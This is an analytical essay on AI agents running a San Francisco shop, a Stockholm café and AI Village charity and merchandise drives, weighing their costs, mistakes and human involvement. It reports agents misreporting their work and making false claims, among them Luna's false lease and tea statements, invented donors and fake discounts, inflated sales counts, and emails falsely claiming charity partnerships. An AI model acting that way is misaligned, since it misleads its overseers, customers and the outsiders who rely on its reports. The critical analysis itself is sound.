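Luna did not schedule anyone for opening day. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000, then panicked*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes a scramble for staff that weekend. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, reports that Luna mistakenly left three days without staff, possibly including opening day. Backlund told Pena that Luna then wrote a series of messages playing down the error.

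It made a similar mistake with the internet connection, booking an early delivery of the router on a Sunday without checking that anyone could be there to receive it. Both times, the agent did the part of the job it could do on a computer but overlooked the need for someone to turn up in person. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a contractor website's menu of countries.

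The stock puzzled visitors. Retail Owners Institute quotes a New York Times reporter who found empty front windows, no signs outside, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and "so many candles". Bloomberg titled its 2026 article *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. Luna also failed to keep its own logo consistent. Gift shops do sell candles, and none of this proves that the goods were unsellable. But a shopkeeper walking past the shelves would have noticed the surplus, while Luna saw the shop only through cameras and records.

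Luna also made false statements. It said it had signed the lease, although the law required a human notary. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not. A few weeks later it told Sherwood News that tea was among its faster-selling goods. The shop could have added tea by then, but its website listed none that spring, though it did list free coffee, honey and olive oil.

In the same interview, Luna said that if the staff formed a union, they would bargain with Luna as the owner. Andon Labs owns the shop and employs the staff, so a union would have to bargain with the company. When the reporter pointed out that Luna had not called back as promised, Luna apologized, explained that it could not make outgoing calls, and blamed the way it had briefed Wren, its voice agent.

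### Supervising staff, and the first dismissal

Luna supervised its staff through Slack and the cameras. After it saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook. Petersson called this "dystopian".

Luna was much less strict about lateness. Its own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. According to Stan, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

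The same employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), drawing on the lab's own blog post, recounts that Luna wrote "STOP" another time, when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended. An agent that sees an employee walking out can try to stop them only by sending a message, and employees have reason to heed its messages only if it eventually acts on them.

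Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended only a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal after staff told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs announced in August that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee.

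Barmann, however, thought the people behind the project seemed to have led Luna to the decision, and the order of events supports him. Asking whether someone is the right fit suggests an answer, particularly to a model that tends to go along with the person it is talking to. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. It also replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. The replays make it less likely that the outcome was a quirk of one model, but they provide little evidence about whether any of the models would have noticed the problem without being asked.

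Petersson said a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. He also warned that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could make future AI bosses worse to work for. Luna, however, was too accommodating here and lost track of its own rules, as the vending agents had. It then replaced the employee too hastily, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and might have been underqualified.

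### Sales, costs and profit

Andon Labs does not appear to have published accounts for the shop, and no report gives its revenue, rent, wages or inference cost. Statements about its finances conflict. On April 22 Pena quoted Backlund as saying that Luna "is making a profit", but by August the shop had sales and no profit. Backlund may have meant only that goods sold for more than they cost, since a shop open for a couple of weeks could hardly have earned back its setup costs.

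The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions "significant financial losses" in its summary. A computer program wrote the summary, which gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how much the shop lost.

Luna told Sherwood News that cash flow was "tight but manageable". It said it was aiming for an average margin of about 35% of the sale price after paying for the goods. Its best-known product, a tungsten cube, cost the shop $162 and sold for $225, a margin of 28%.

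Even if those figures are right, the shop needs a lot of customers. At a 35% margin, it must sell nearly $3 of goods to cover each $1 of rent, wages and other running costs. The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to its website. If one employee at a time staffed it for $20 an hour (an assumed wage), it would need sales of about $3,200 a week to cover wages, or about 43 of its $75 hoodies. It would need further sales to cover rent in an expensive neighborhood.

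Pressure to reach that level may have been low. Johnson, the store lead, told Axios in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), "We're not pushing sales". He said that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years so the agent could learn without having to turn a profit. Axios describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic, but *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in Andon Labs, lists it as a separate company founded in 2023. Andon Labs has also said that the shop is not a commercial venture. So Luna had instructions to make a profit, but the people around it were mainly interested in watching what it did. A shopkeeper with a bank loan would have had more reason to cut costs or change the stock quickly.

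### Who made the decisions?

On the website, Luna claims credit for every product, every hire and every decision about how the shop looks. Readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, doubted this, and one asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, but did not provide logs. It said it made dozens of decisions a day, and that week had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals to sell local artists' work and changed the staff schedule. It said no person had approved these decisions first, though it had asked the board for help when a checkout tool broke.

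Melissa Ayr, a local artist, told Axios that she had negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would show and on what terms. One visitor tried to bargain over a hoodie and get Luna to reveal its margins, and failed at both. This was a clear improvement on the early vending agents, which gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

But Luna's own statements are poor evidence of how independent it was. They also served as publicity for the shop, and Luna had already falsely claimed to have signed a lease. It wrote that no engineers were "pulling levers behind a curtain", but later told Sherwood News that a board approved major decisions and corrected its ordering. An agent's account may also leave out some of the help it gets, since people can repair its software or change its prompt without telling it.

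The dismissal has the best public record of who did what, because reporters could use conversation logs between Luna and the lab. According to those logs, people were much more involved than the phrase "AI boss" suggests. They may have been less involved in hiring, but we can't tell without a similar record of those decisions. Bottleneck Labs published full logs of its agents' runs, and a shop could do the same if it first removed its employees' and customers' private information.

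### Customers who came to see the AI

Luna sent pitches to journalists, and the shop got far more coverage than a new gift shop normally would. Its website advertised a front-page article in The New York Times and reports by USA Today, NBC News and the local station KRON4. Some customers the Axios reporter met had made a special trip after hearing about the experiment, while others learned about it as they walked in. Pena also found that the experiment was attracting many people.

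Luna conceded in its reply to the sceptics that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. The interest in the tungsten cube may have come from publicity too. Luna reported emails, calls and online reviews asking about it, and metal cubes were already a running joke among people who had followed the vending machine at Anthropic.

Luna's pitches to reporters worked largely because an AI was sending them, and Andon Labs had created that story by opening the shop. Getting press coverage is a real business skill, but reporters would not visit every shop if a hundred agents opened gift shops. Sales in the first months therefore probably overstate what the same agent could earn in an ordinary shop. The money HustleGPT raised in 2023 similarly depended on its creator's online following.

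Luna did not make a profit despite free national publicity and a shop in a wealthy neighborhood, which makes the lack of profit more telling. But curious visitors are not necessarily good customers. Some came to test the agent, and the Axios reporter thought most of the goods were probably available on Amazon. Sales to people who came back, or who did not know about the AI when they walked in, would be a better measure of Luna's ability as a shopkeeper, but no published figures separate those sales from the rest.

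## Andon Café: an AI manager runs a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager was Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Two baristas made the coffee and took Mona's instructions over Slack. Mona had to order fresh bread and pastries, so a bad order did harm sooner than at Luna's shop in San Francisco, where unsold candles could stay on the shelf. Mona handled most of the one-off tasks of opening the café well but was poor at the daily ordering. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had yet to make a profit in mid-November.

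### Opening the café

Andon Labs signed the lease and gave Mona a budget of just over $21,000. The lab's announcement, summarized in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, presented the project as the San Francisco experiment with European bureaucracy added. Hanna Petersson of the lab's technical staff said Mona had simple instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out the operational details by itself.

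Mona then set up electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and got a permit for outdoor seating, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on an Associated Press report.

Mona applied for the permit through the Swedish police's online service. The service did not require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use to log in and sign documents. BankID belongs to a person, so Mona would otherwise have needed a human's help. Its first application included a sketch of the seating it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

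The hiring also went well. The first line of the job advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring, which Luna's advertisements in San Francisco had left out. About 30 people applied, including some with doctorates and some from technology companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona passed over those candidates for people who could make coffee. Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, dressed up for a Zoom interview but heard only a voice. Sweden's labor protection authorities later inspected the café, and it passed, Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026).

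Most of this work was close to a series of separate tasks with clear limits. A permit application has set fields and ends when the police approve it, and an electricity contract needs signing only once. The organization receiving the paperwork also often catches mistakes. The police returned the bad sketch, so Mona learned that something was wrong and could try again. A wholesaler has much less reason to question an order for too many napkins.

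The account of what Mona did comes from Andon Labs, so it is uncertain how much people helped with the opening. On Hacker News, one reader pointed out that if a person posts the advertisement, gathers the candidates and asks a model to pick one, the model is not managing anything. Another thought Stockholm was a good place for the experiment because so much of its bureaucracy is online. By June, a woman from Andon Labs who lived nearby was looking after the cash register and the technical side, though she rarely came in.

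### What Mona ordered

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that called for fresh. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk, four first-aid kits and industrial-sized trash bags. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

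Some of these orders did little damage. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated that 50 to 80 people came in each day in the first weeks. At one napkin each, 6,000 napkins would last two and a half to four months, and they do not go bad. The bread orders were much smaller but did more harm. On some days Mona bought too much. On others it missed the order, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu and the café lost those sales for the day.

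Mona left suppliers and baristas to deal with some of its mistakes. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. It asked the baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their own credit cards. It also messaged them at midnight, while praising them as "absolute legends". One barista told a local newspaper that he worried before every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered. He still liked working there, and said that Mona would have struggled without him.

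### Forgotten purchases

Hanna Petersson blamed the ordering on Mona's limited context window. She said that once an order had dropped out of the window, Mona completely forgot having placed it. Without a record of the earlier order, an agent that sees a café needs gloves orders them again. Luna had the same problem with its employee handbook, which Stan reports Luna had written.

If the software always showed the model a stock ledger, like the inventory system Anthropic gave its office shop, that would probably prevent repeat orders of this kind. A list of deadlines would help with the bread, since Mona could check each afternoon whether it had placed the next day's order. With a record of daily sales, it could also estimate how many loaves to buy.

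But forgetting doesn't explain all the mistakes. Mona ordered the eggs in the first week, when it had few past orders to forget. To avoid that mistake, it needed to know what equipment the kitchen had, and its suggestion about the oven shows it also misjudged what the equipment could do. Mona correctly noticed and remembered the problem that the canned tomatoes were meant to solve, but they were a bad solution. If the 3,000 gloves came in a single order, which none of the reports rules out, Mona misjudged the quantity, and a ledger would have recorded the mistake without preventing it.

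InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026) quotes another explanation, from the Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko. He thought Andon Labs had told the AI to run a café without giving it proper limits, not that the AI was stupid. This fits the bulk orders well, since a cap on order size would have prevented those for napkins and gloves, whatever Mona remembered. Anthropic had told the agent in its office shop how many items each slot and the storeroom could hold. Limits would not have made Mona order the bread on time, though. Whoever sets them also takes over part of the manager's job, and Andon Labs wanted to see how much of that job the agent could do by itself.

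Mona was also bad at keeping track of the physical café. It scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. According to Nextgov/FCW, it booked an event for 150 people and failed to tell the staff. InternetUA reports that Mona told a barista to expect 150 people when nobody had planned an event. The accounts differ on whether Mona failed to pass on a real booking, which better records might have prevented, or invented one.

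### "Business boomed" and "out of business"

The café took in 44,000 kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) in its first two weeks. Andon Labs cited this figure as evidence that the café was working despite the mistakes, and said that Mona had received a large number of messages from customers. One customer wanted to give away coffee, so Mona sold him 300 codes, each good for a free cup, for 9,000 kronor. A startup paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months.

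Those two deals made up more than a quarter of the sales. They show that Mona could negotiate with people who wrote to it, but the café could not expect such offers every fortnight, and it still had to make the 300 coffees. The other 32,000 kronor comes to about 2,300 a day, or 29 to 46 kronor for each of the 50 to 80 daily customers. That is roughly one coffee each at the 30 kronor Mona charged for the prepaid ones.

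By the second week of May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, according to an Associated Press report in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On May 12, Futurism published Landymore's article under a headline that said Gemini was "Inexorably Driving It Out of Business". Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

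Both headlines describe the same few weeks. PYMNTS looked at the first two weeks of trading, when the new café found plenty of customers. Landymore looked at the cash balance, which fell by more than $16,000 in about a month of trading. Neither figure is the café's operating profit or loss, because revenue leaves out costs such as beans, and the fall in cash includes the full price of equipment that the café will use for years. If the café's takings went into the same account, it had spent about $22,000 by then, including the $5,700 from customers.

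Setup costs probably account for much more of the fall in the balance than the needless supplies Landymore blamed, since napkins, gloves and canned tomatoes are cheap even by the thousand. A human owner would have had to pay many of those setup costs too. A better test was whether the café could cover its running costs once it had paid for the opening, and the May figures came too early to show that.

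### A different model behind the counter

Some time between the May reports and a visit by a Nextgov/FCW columnist in June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak, the barista, believed the lab wanted to compare how the two models managed the business. He had found the Gemini version of Mona relaxed. It considered ideas, answered when it got round to it and did not push. The new version checked stock down to the box, and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

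The new Mona was also careful with money. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, it looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. It agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they went bad before anyone bought them.

On the day of the visit, however, most of the menu was unavailable. The columnist asked for a cinnamon bun, and Grzelczak said that Mona had not ordered any. The café had gone from overstocking many items to not having enough to sell. This also makes the context window a less complete explanation, because a manager that asks about stock down to the box should have the information that there are no buns. It still has to use that information to place the order.

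A screen on the wall showed that the café had 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 (about $28,000), a fall of 94% since March 15. The balance had fallen by another 715 kronor that morning. The starting figure is higher than the $21,000 reported in May, perhaps because the lab added money or because the screen included something the earlier figure left out. The 94% fall again includes setup costs, because the period began a month before the café opened.

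This before-and-after comparison in one café is weak evidence that Gemini orders too much and GPT-5.5 too little, because several other things had changed by June. The setup was finished, so Mona had fewer things to buy. Little cash remained, so any sensible manager would have placed smaller orders. The staff had had weeks to learn which of Mona's ideas to resist, and some of the novelty had probably worn off for customers. The evidence on stock in June also comes from only one visit and one barista.

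Andon Labs could test this more fairly by giving both models the same stock records, sales history and bank balance and comparing the orders they place. It did something similar after the dismissal in San Francisco, replaying the case with other models. Alternating the two models at the café every few weeks would also help, because customers and seasons would then affect both.

### Fewer than ten purchases a day

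Tuutti reports that in November the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. Trade had apparently fallen by at least 80% since spring, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the spring one counted customers, not purchases. On many days, running Mona's model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

This is one of the few published comparisons of an agent's inference cost with its revenue. If each purchase brought in about as much as the average customer did in April, ten purchases would total less than 500 kronor, or around $50. Mona probably cost tens of dollars a day, much less than a human manager's wages. But on days with ten purchases, the café had nothing left for coffee beans, baristas or rent, and even a free model would not have made it profitable.

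A Hacker News reader had predicted something like this in the spring, arguing that the early sales came from Stockholm's technology scene visiting a gimmick. The fall in trade fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people stopped coming because the café often had little to eat. If the shelves stayed as bare as they were in June, both causes were probably at work, and Mona could have done something only about the food shortage. In June, Mona told the columnist that it wanted a neighborhood café that people would visit for the novelty of an AI manager but that still felt human. It added that the café had to make money "because otherwise we cannot survive".

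### People who had not agreed to take part

The baristas knew they would be working for an AI, and customers could read about it on the screen, but the suppliers and the police had not chosen to deal with one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he did not think it was ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" like this. His examples were the emergency emails and the sketch of a street Mona had never seen. He argued that a human operator should stay involved whenever an agent's actions affect outsiders.

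On Hacker News, some readers thought he was making too much of it. Suppliers deal with unreasonable customers all the time and can charge for late changes or drop a customer who causes too much trouble. Small businesses also often send the authorities applications that need correcting. However, the police cannot drop an applicant or bill for the extra work, so this defense applies less well to them than to suppliers.

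Another reader replied that only the person spends time when dealing with an agent, whereas two people dealing with each other both do. I think this is the stronger point.

A café owner who has to write each emergency email has a reason to check the order first, but Mona could send five with almost no effort. This is a small nuisance when one café does it, but it could take up a lot of suppliers' and officials' time if thousands did.

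Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. He warned that without the right organization around the AI, mistakes that nobody notices could hurt people.

Andon Labs does not appear to have answered Willison directly. It said in its announcement that it wanted to show publicly what AI can do and prompt an earlier discussion of what people want a future with AI employers to look like. Hanna Petersson said the lab wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. These are reasons for running the experiment, but they don't explain why it should burden suppliers and the police without asking them.

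The lab also disagrees with Willison's remedy in principle. According to Business Today, it tests agents that act alone because it believes that keeping humans in the loop is an illusion that will not hold at scale. Even so, it could have had someone read Mona's applications to the authorities and its emergency emails before they went out, and counted the ones that person stopped. The police would not have received the sketch, but the lab would still have learned that Mona had drawn it.

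## AI Village: agents raise money for charity and sell merchandise

Andon Labs gave the agents running its shop and café tens of thousands of dollars to start with. The agents in AI Village had no budget, but they had computers, email accounts and an audience, since anyone could watch them work online. In spring 2025 they raised $1,984 for charity. A year later, newer models that were much better at building websites, games and videos raised $510. The audience, the rules and the amount of human help had also changed, so the lower total doesn't show that the newer models were worse at raising money.

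The project belongs to AI Digest, a publication of the non-profit Sage. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. AI Digest started with four agents. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the agents see their computers through screenshots. About every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember, then clears the rest of its context window. Sometimes an agent doesn't tweet again because its notes left out that it has a Twitter account.

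The agents talk to each other in a group chat. In the early months viewers could write there too, and they got agents unstuck, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them.

### Spring 2025: $1,984 for two charities

The first drive ran for 30 days, about two hours a day, between April 2 and May 9, 2025. Four agents at a time had to choose a charity together and raise as much as they could for it. According to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*, they searched the web and wrote up candidates, and OpenAI's o1 made a comparison spreadsheet. GPT-4o favoured the World Wildlife Fund. According to AI Digest's *o1*, a machine-written profile, o1 reviewed the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell and reported that Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500. The group chose Helen Keller International.

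Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a donation page for Helen Keller International on JustGiving, a fundraising website. The agents later added a second page for Malaria Consortium, which o1 described in its notes as the option for donors in the European Union. The drive had raised $300 after a week and $400 by mid-April. The agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 for Malaria Consortium, against a combined target of $7,000.

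AI Digest replaced weaker models as better ones came out. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout, and Tekofsky calls it the clear top performer. The table combines her account with the profile of o1 and a similar profile, AI Digest's *GPT-4o*.

| Model | Contribution | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (whole drive) | Donation page, Twitter account, public question session, press release, forum post | Wrote a thank-you email to an address it had made up |
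| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (until April 24) | Early charity research | Failed to set up a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was succeeding |
| GPT-4o (until April 15) | Drafted rewards for reaching donation milestones | Kept pausing itself; got stuck on the PIN screen of a cryptocurrency wallet |
| o1 (until April 16) | Charity research, comments on Reddit | Spent six days failing to email a press release |
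| GPT-4.1 (from April 15) | Documents that mostly went unused | Misreported other agents' work; staff told it to sleep |
| o3 (from April 16) | Campaign images | Trouble sharing the files |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (from April 24) | Found a way to share a banner image when the usual one kept failing | Stopped to tutor a visitor in mathematics, in Spanish |

o1 also invented donors. When Binksmith pressed it about its fundraising strategy, it described three philanthropists and a family foundation, then said it could not confirm who they were. None of them existed.

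Tekofsky concluded that all the agents were bad at setting priorities. They spent much of their time on Google Docs, progress trackers and reports, until staff urged them to do something else. Then they often followed whatever a visitor suggested, or didn't know what to do next. They may have kept going back to documents because they could finish them without relying on anyone else, as they had to for donations, and because models get much of their training on tasks they can complete alone. Nobody tested this explanation in the Village.

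The agents also had trouble using websites. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot while it was still earning the reputation points required to post in the relevant forums. The Claude agents declined to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot", which was honest but kept them off some sites. More often, the agents missed the buttons they were trying to click.

The Village ran for 66 hours during this drive, according to AI Digest's timeline. With four agents, that is 264 agent-hours and about $7.50 raised per agent-hour, not counting the time of the staff and viewers who helped. Donors gave directly to the charities, so the agents never controlled the money. Asking for gifts to a well-known charity is much easier than asking strangers to trust an AI with their money.

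### Four merchandise shops

On June 26, 2025, AI Digest told four agents to open competing merchandise shops and said the one with the most profit after nearly three weeks would win. The agents mostly used Printful, a company that prints a shirt or sticker only after a customer orders it, so they needed no stock. They had no money for advertising. Staff let them use Binksmith's details when a site had to verify a person's identity, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs for the two Claude agents.

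Viewers then flooded the chat with fake market news, according to the machine-written log in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that a presidential decree subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear instead. But viewers also helped the agents. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a "Create store" button until a viewer pointed out that its shop's name was too long.

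Partway through the contest, AI Digest closed the chat to the public to see what the agents would do without advice. Gemini then spent most of the remaining time struggling with its computer. It reported one bug after another and published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Staff stepped in on the tenth working day and found that it had mostly been clicking in the wrong places. One supposed bug was that Printful wouldn't let it sell shirts for less than they cost to make. The episode suggests that an agent in trouble could lose a lot of time without viewers to correct it, although viewers had also caused some of the trouble earlier.

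Claude Opus 4 promoted its shop with more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish instantly. The articles contained invented sales patterns and a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 tried the checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold shirts for $14.99 and emailed influencers, but the messages bounced because it had guessed a domain that did not exist.

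Binksmith checked the agents' Printful accounts at the end and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025):

| Agent | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 40 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | 0 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | 48 | $979 | $255 |

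Three of the four agents were wrong about their own sales. The combined total they reported was close to the real one only because their errors nearly cancelled out. Opus had misread Printful's order page, and Binksmith suspected that o3 and Gemini had not looked at theirs recently. Gemini was also wrong about when it listed its shirt. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, it writes that it raced to list the shirt on the last day, but the human editors add that its shop had been open for 13 days and the shirt had been up for five. AI Digest's log of the contest repeats some of these errors, including that Gemini never listed a product and that o3 sold nothing, probably because the model that summarised the transcripts relied on the agents' own accounts.

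The shops made a profit, which neither Luna's shop nor Mona's café had done as of the latest reports. But losing money would have been hard, because the Village agents paid no rent or wages and Printful made each item only after someone had bought it. The profit was about $2 per agent-hour over the contest's 31 hours, not counting the cost of running the models.

The organisers acknowledge in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) that Village viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers. One viewer bought a T-shirt in extra small, too small to wear, because the shop offered no other size. The agents had not realised that they had to select each size separately on Printful. When Opus tried to fix its listing, it managed to save only 5XL. Someone who just wanted a T-shirt would probably have bought one elsewhere, which suggests that much of the $979 reflected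 support for the agents rather than demand for their products.

### Spring 2026: better campaign material, $510

AI Digest marked the Village's first anniversary in April 2026 with another charity drive. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and set a target of $5,000. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro described a team of twelve, which was probably an exaggeration for at least part of the drive. By mid-April the Village had two chat rooms, and according to AI Digest's log, the agents in one of them were playing a role-playing game they had built. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the campaign work described in the log, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 joined for the last few days.

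These agents produced far more than the 2025 team had. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies, and published videos on YouTube. A viewer called Minuteandone, who had no access to the chat but could comment elsewhere, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same viewer reported broken links, suggested making a game, and complained that an automatic thank-you letter felt like lying because the thanks did not come from the agents. The agents fixed the problems, often within minutes.

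They did much worse at finding people to see all this. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of their promotion went to other AIs. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before. GPT-5.4 also spent time repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor events, much as the 2025 agents had used progress trackers.

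For much of the drive, the agents aimed at the wrong target because they had mistaken $232, a figure on one of the previous year's pages, for the whole 2025 total. When they reached $235, they announced in gemini-3-1-pro's *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* that they had beaten the record. After Binksmith corrected them on April 14, they changed their target right away and raised about another $200 before the drive ended. The final total was $510 from 17 donors.

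Tekofsky writes that AI Digest aimed for about as many hours as in the first drive. If the 2026 agents also had about 66 hours, the four main ones raised about $1.90 per agent-hour. For a team of twelve, the rate would have been about 64 cents. The drive almost certainly cost more than it raised. Binksmith says the Village's computing and infrastructure cost around $10,000 a month in mid-2026. If only a quarter of that went on the fundraising agents, three weeks would have cost about $1,700.

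### Why donations fell

Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that people were less excited to follow the agents, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She attributes the drop in excitement to two changes. The public could no longer write in the chat to encourage and help the agents, and agents had become an ordinary part of many people's work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty.

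Donors' messages fit this account. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), one donor calls the agents "precious", another calls them "trailblazers of a great experiment", and a third writes that anything that thinks is a brother. One gift came from a person and their own Claude agent, who had met the Village agents during an earlier project. One comment also praised the charity, but most were about the agents. If these comments were typical, the donations mostly reflected how much people liked the agents and the project, and only partly how well the agents made the case for Doctors Without Borders.

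The number of donors fell by about a third, from 26 to 17 (or by slightly less if someone gave to both charities in 2025). The average gift fell much more, from $76 to $30. A smaller audience would explain the drop in donors, but the drop in gift size suggests that the remaining donors were also less committed, or that a few generous viewers had greatly raised the 2025 average.

Viewers in the 2025 chat could correct an agent's mistakes, waste its time or become donors. The contest with the fake squirrel news shows that open chat could hurt the agents' work. But a viewer who had spent an hour helping an agent with a form also had a personal reason to give. With the chat closed to viewers, the agents lost both this help and viewers' personal attachment in 2026, and the totals can't show which loss mattered more.

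By 2026 AI Digest had also restricted the agents' outreach, a change that Tekofsky does not mention but that probably mattered a good deal. In 2025 the agents could send press releases and post on Reddit and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. AI Digest had good reasons for the restriction. Late in 2025, Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to promote a poverty-benefits tool and a game, and most of the emails made false claims about partnerships with charities or the game's number of users. In December AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and one emailed its thanks to the programmer Rob Pike. Willison reproduced the message on his blog, and Gizmodo reported Pike's furious reply. AI Digest then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

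During the 2026 drive, this rule also covered websites. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) writes that it had to cancel a planned campaign on Indie Hackers, a forum for people starting online businesses, and that Hacker News and the EA Forum were off limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) had already posted an appeal on the EA Forum, where a commenter warned that it might be spam. Moderators at the blogging site Hashnode deleted another post.

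AI Digest later let the agents ask for permission to contact people. On the day it introduced the request tool, a bug lost all their requests. Binksmith says staff approve a message if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. An appeal for donations will often fail that test, since it asks the recipient to give something. Much of the agents' promotion went to ClawPrint and similar sites, which Tekofsky attributes to habit, because they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village. That may be right, but the permission rule also helps explain it, since the agents could contact other AIs without permission and had few other places for promotion.

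### What a fair comparison would need

The two drives also differed in the charity, the donation website and the team of models. The agents worked two hours a day for more than five weeks in 2025, and four hours a day for little more than three weeks in 2026. The total hours were similar, but people had fewer days in 2026 to hear about the campaign and donate.

Tekofsky says that 2025 models were obviously not better fundraisers, and describes the Village as a field experiment that does not isolate causes. The scaffolding is a less likely explanation than the audience. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies.

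A controlled version would run old and new models at the same time, raising money for the same charity on the same donation website. Each team would start with new social media accounts, work for the same number of days and follow the same rules about contacting people. AI Digest would have to promote every team equally or not at all. It could then repeat the trial with the chat open for half of the teams to measure the effect of human help. It should also count separately any gifts from people who already followed the Village, since those gifts are weak evidence that an agent can persuade strangers to donate.

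Each arm would need several teams, because one generous viewer could decide a contest between two. With only 17 donors, a single $500 gift would have nearly doubled the 2026 total. Retired models might be hard to include, because companies eventually shut them down. A group of human volunteers with the same computers, hours and rules would be easier to arrange, and would also show how much anyone could have raised when unable to write to strangers.

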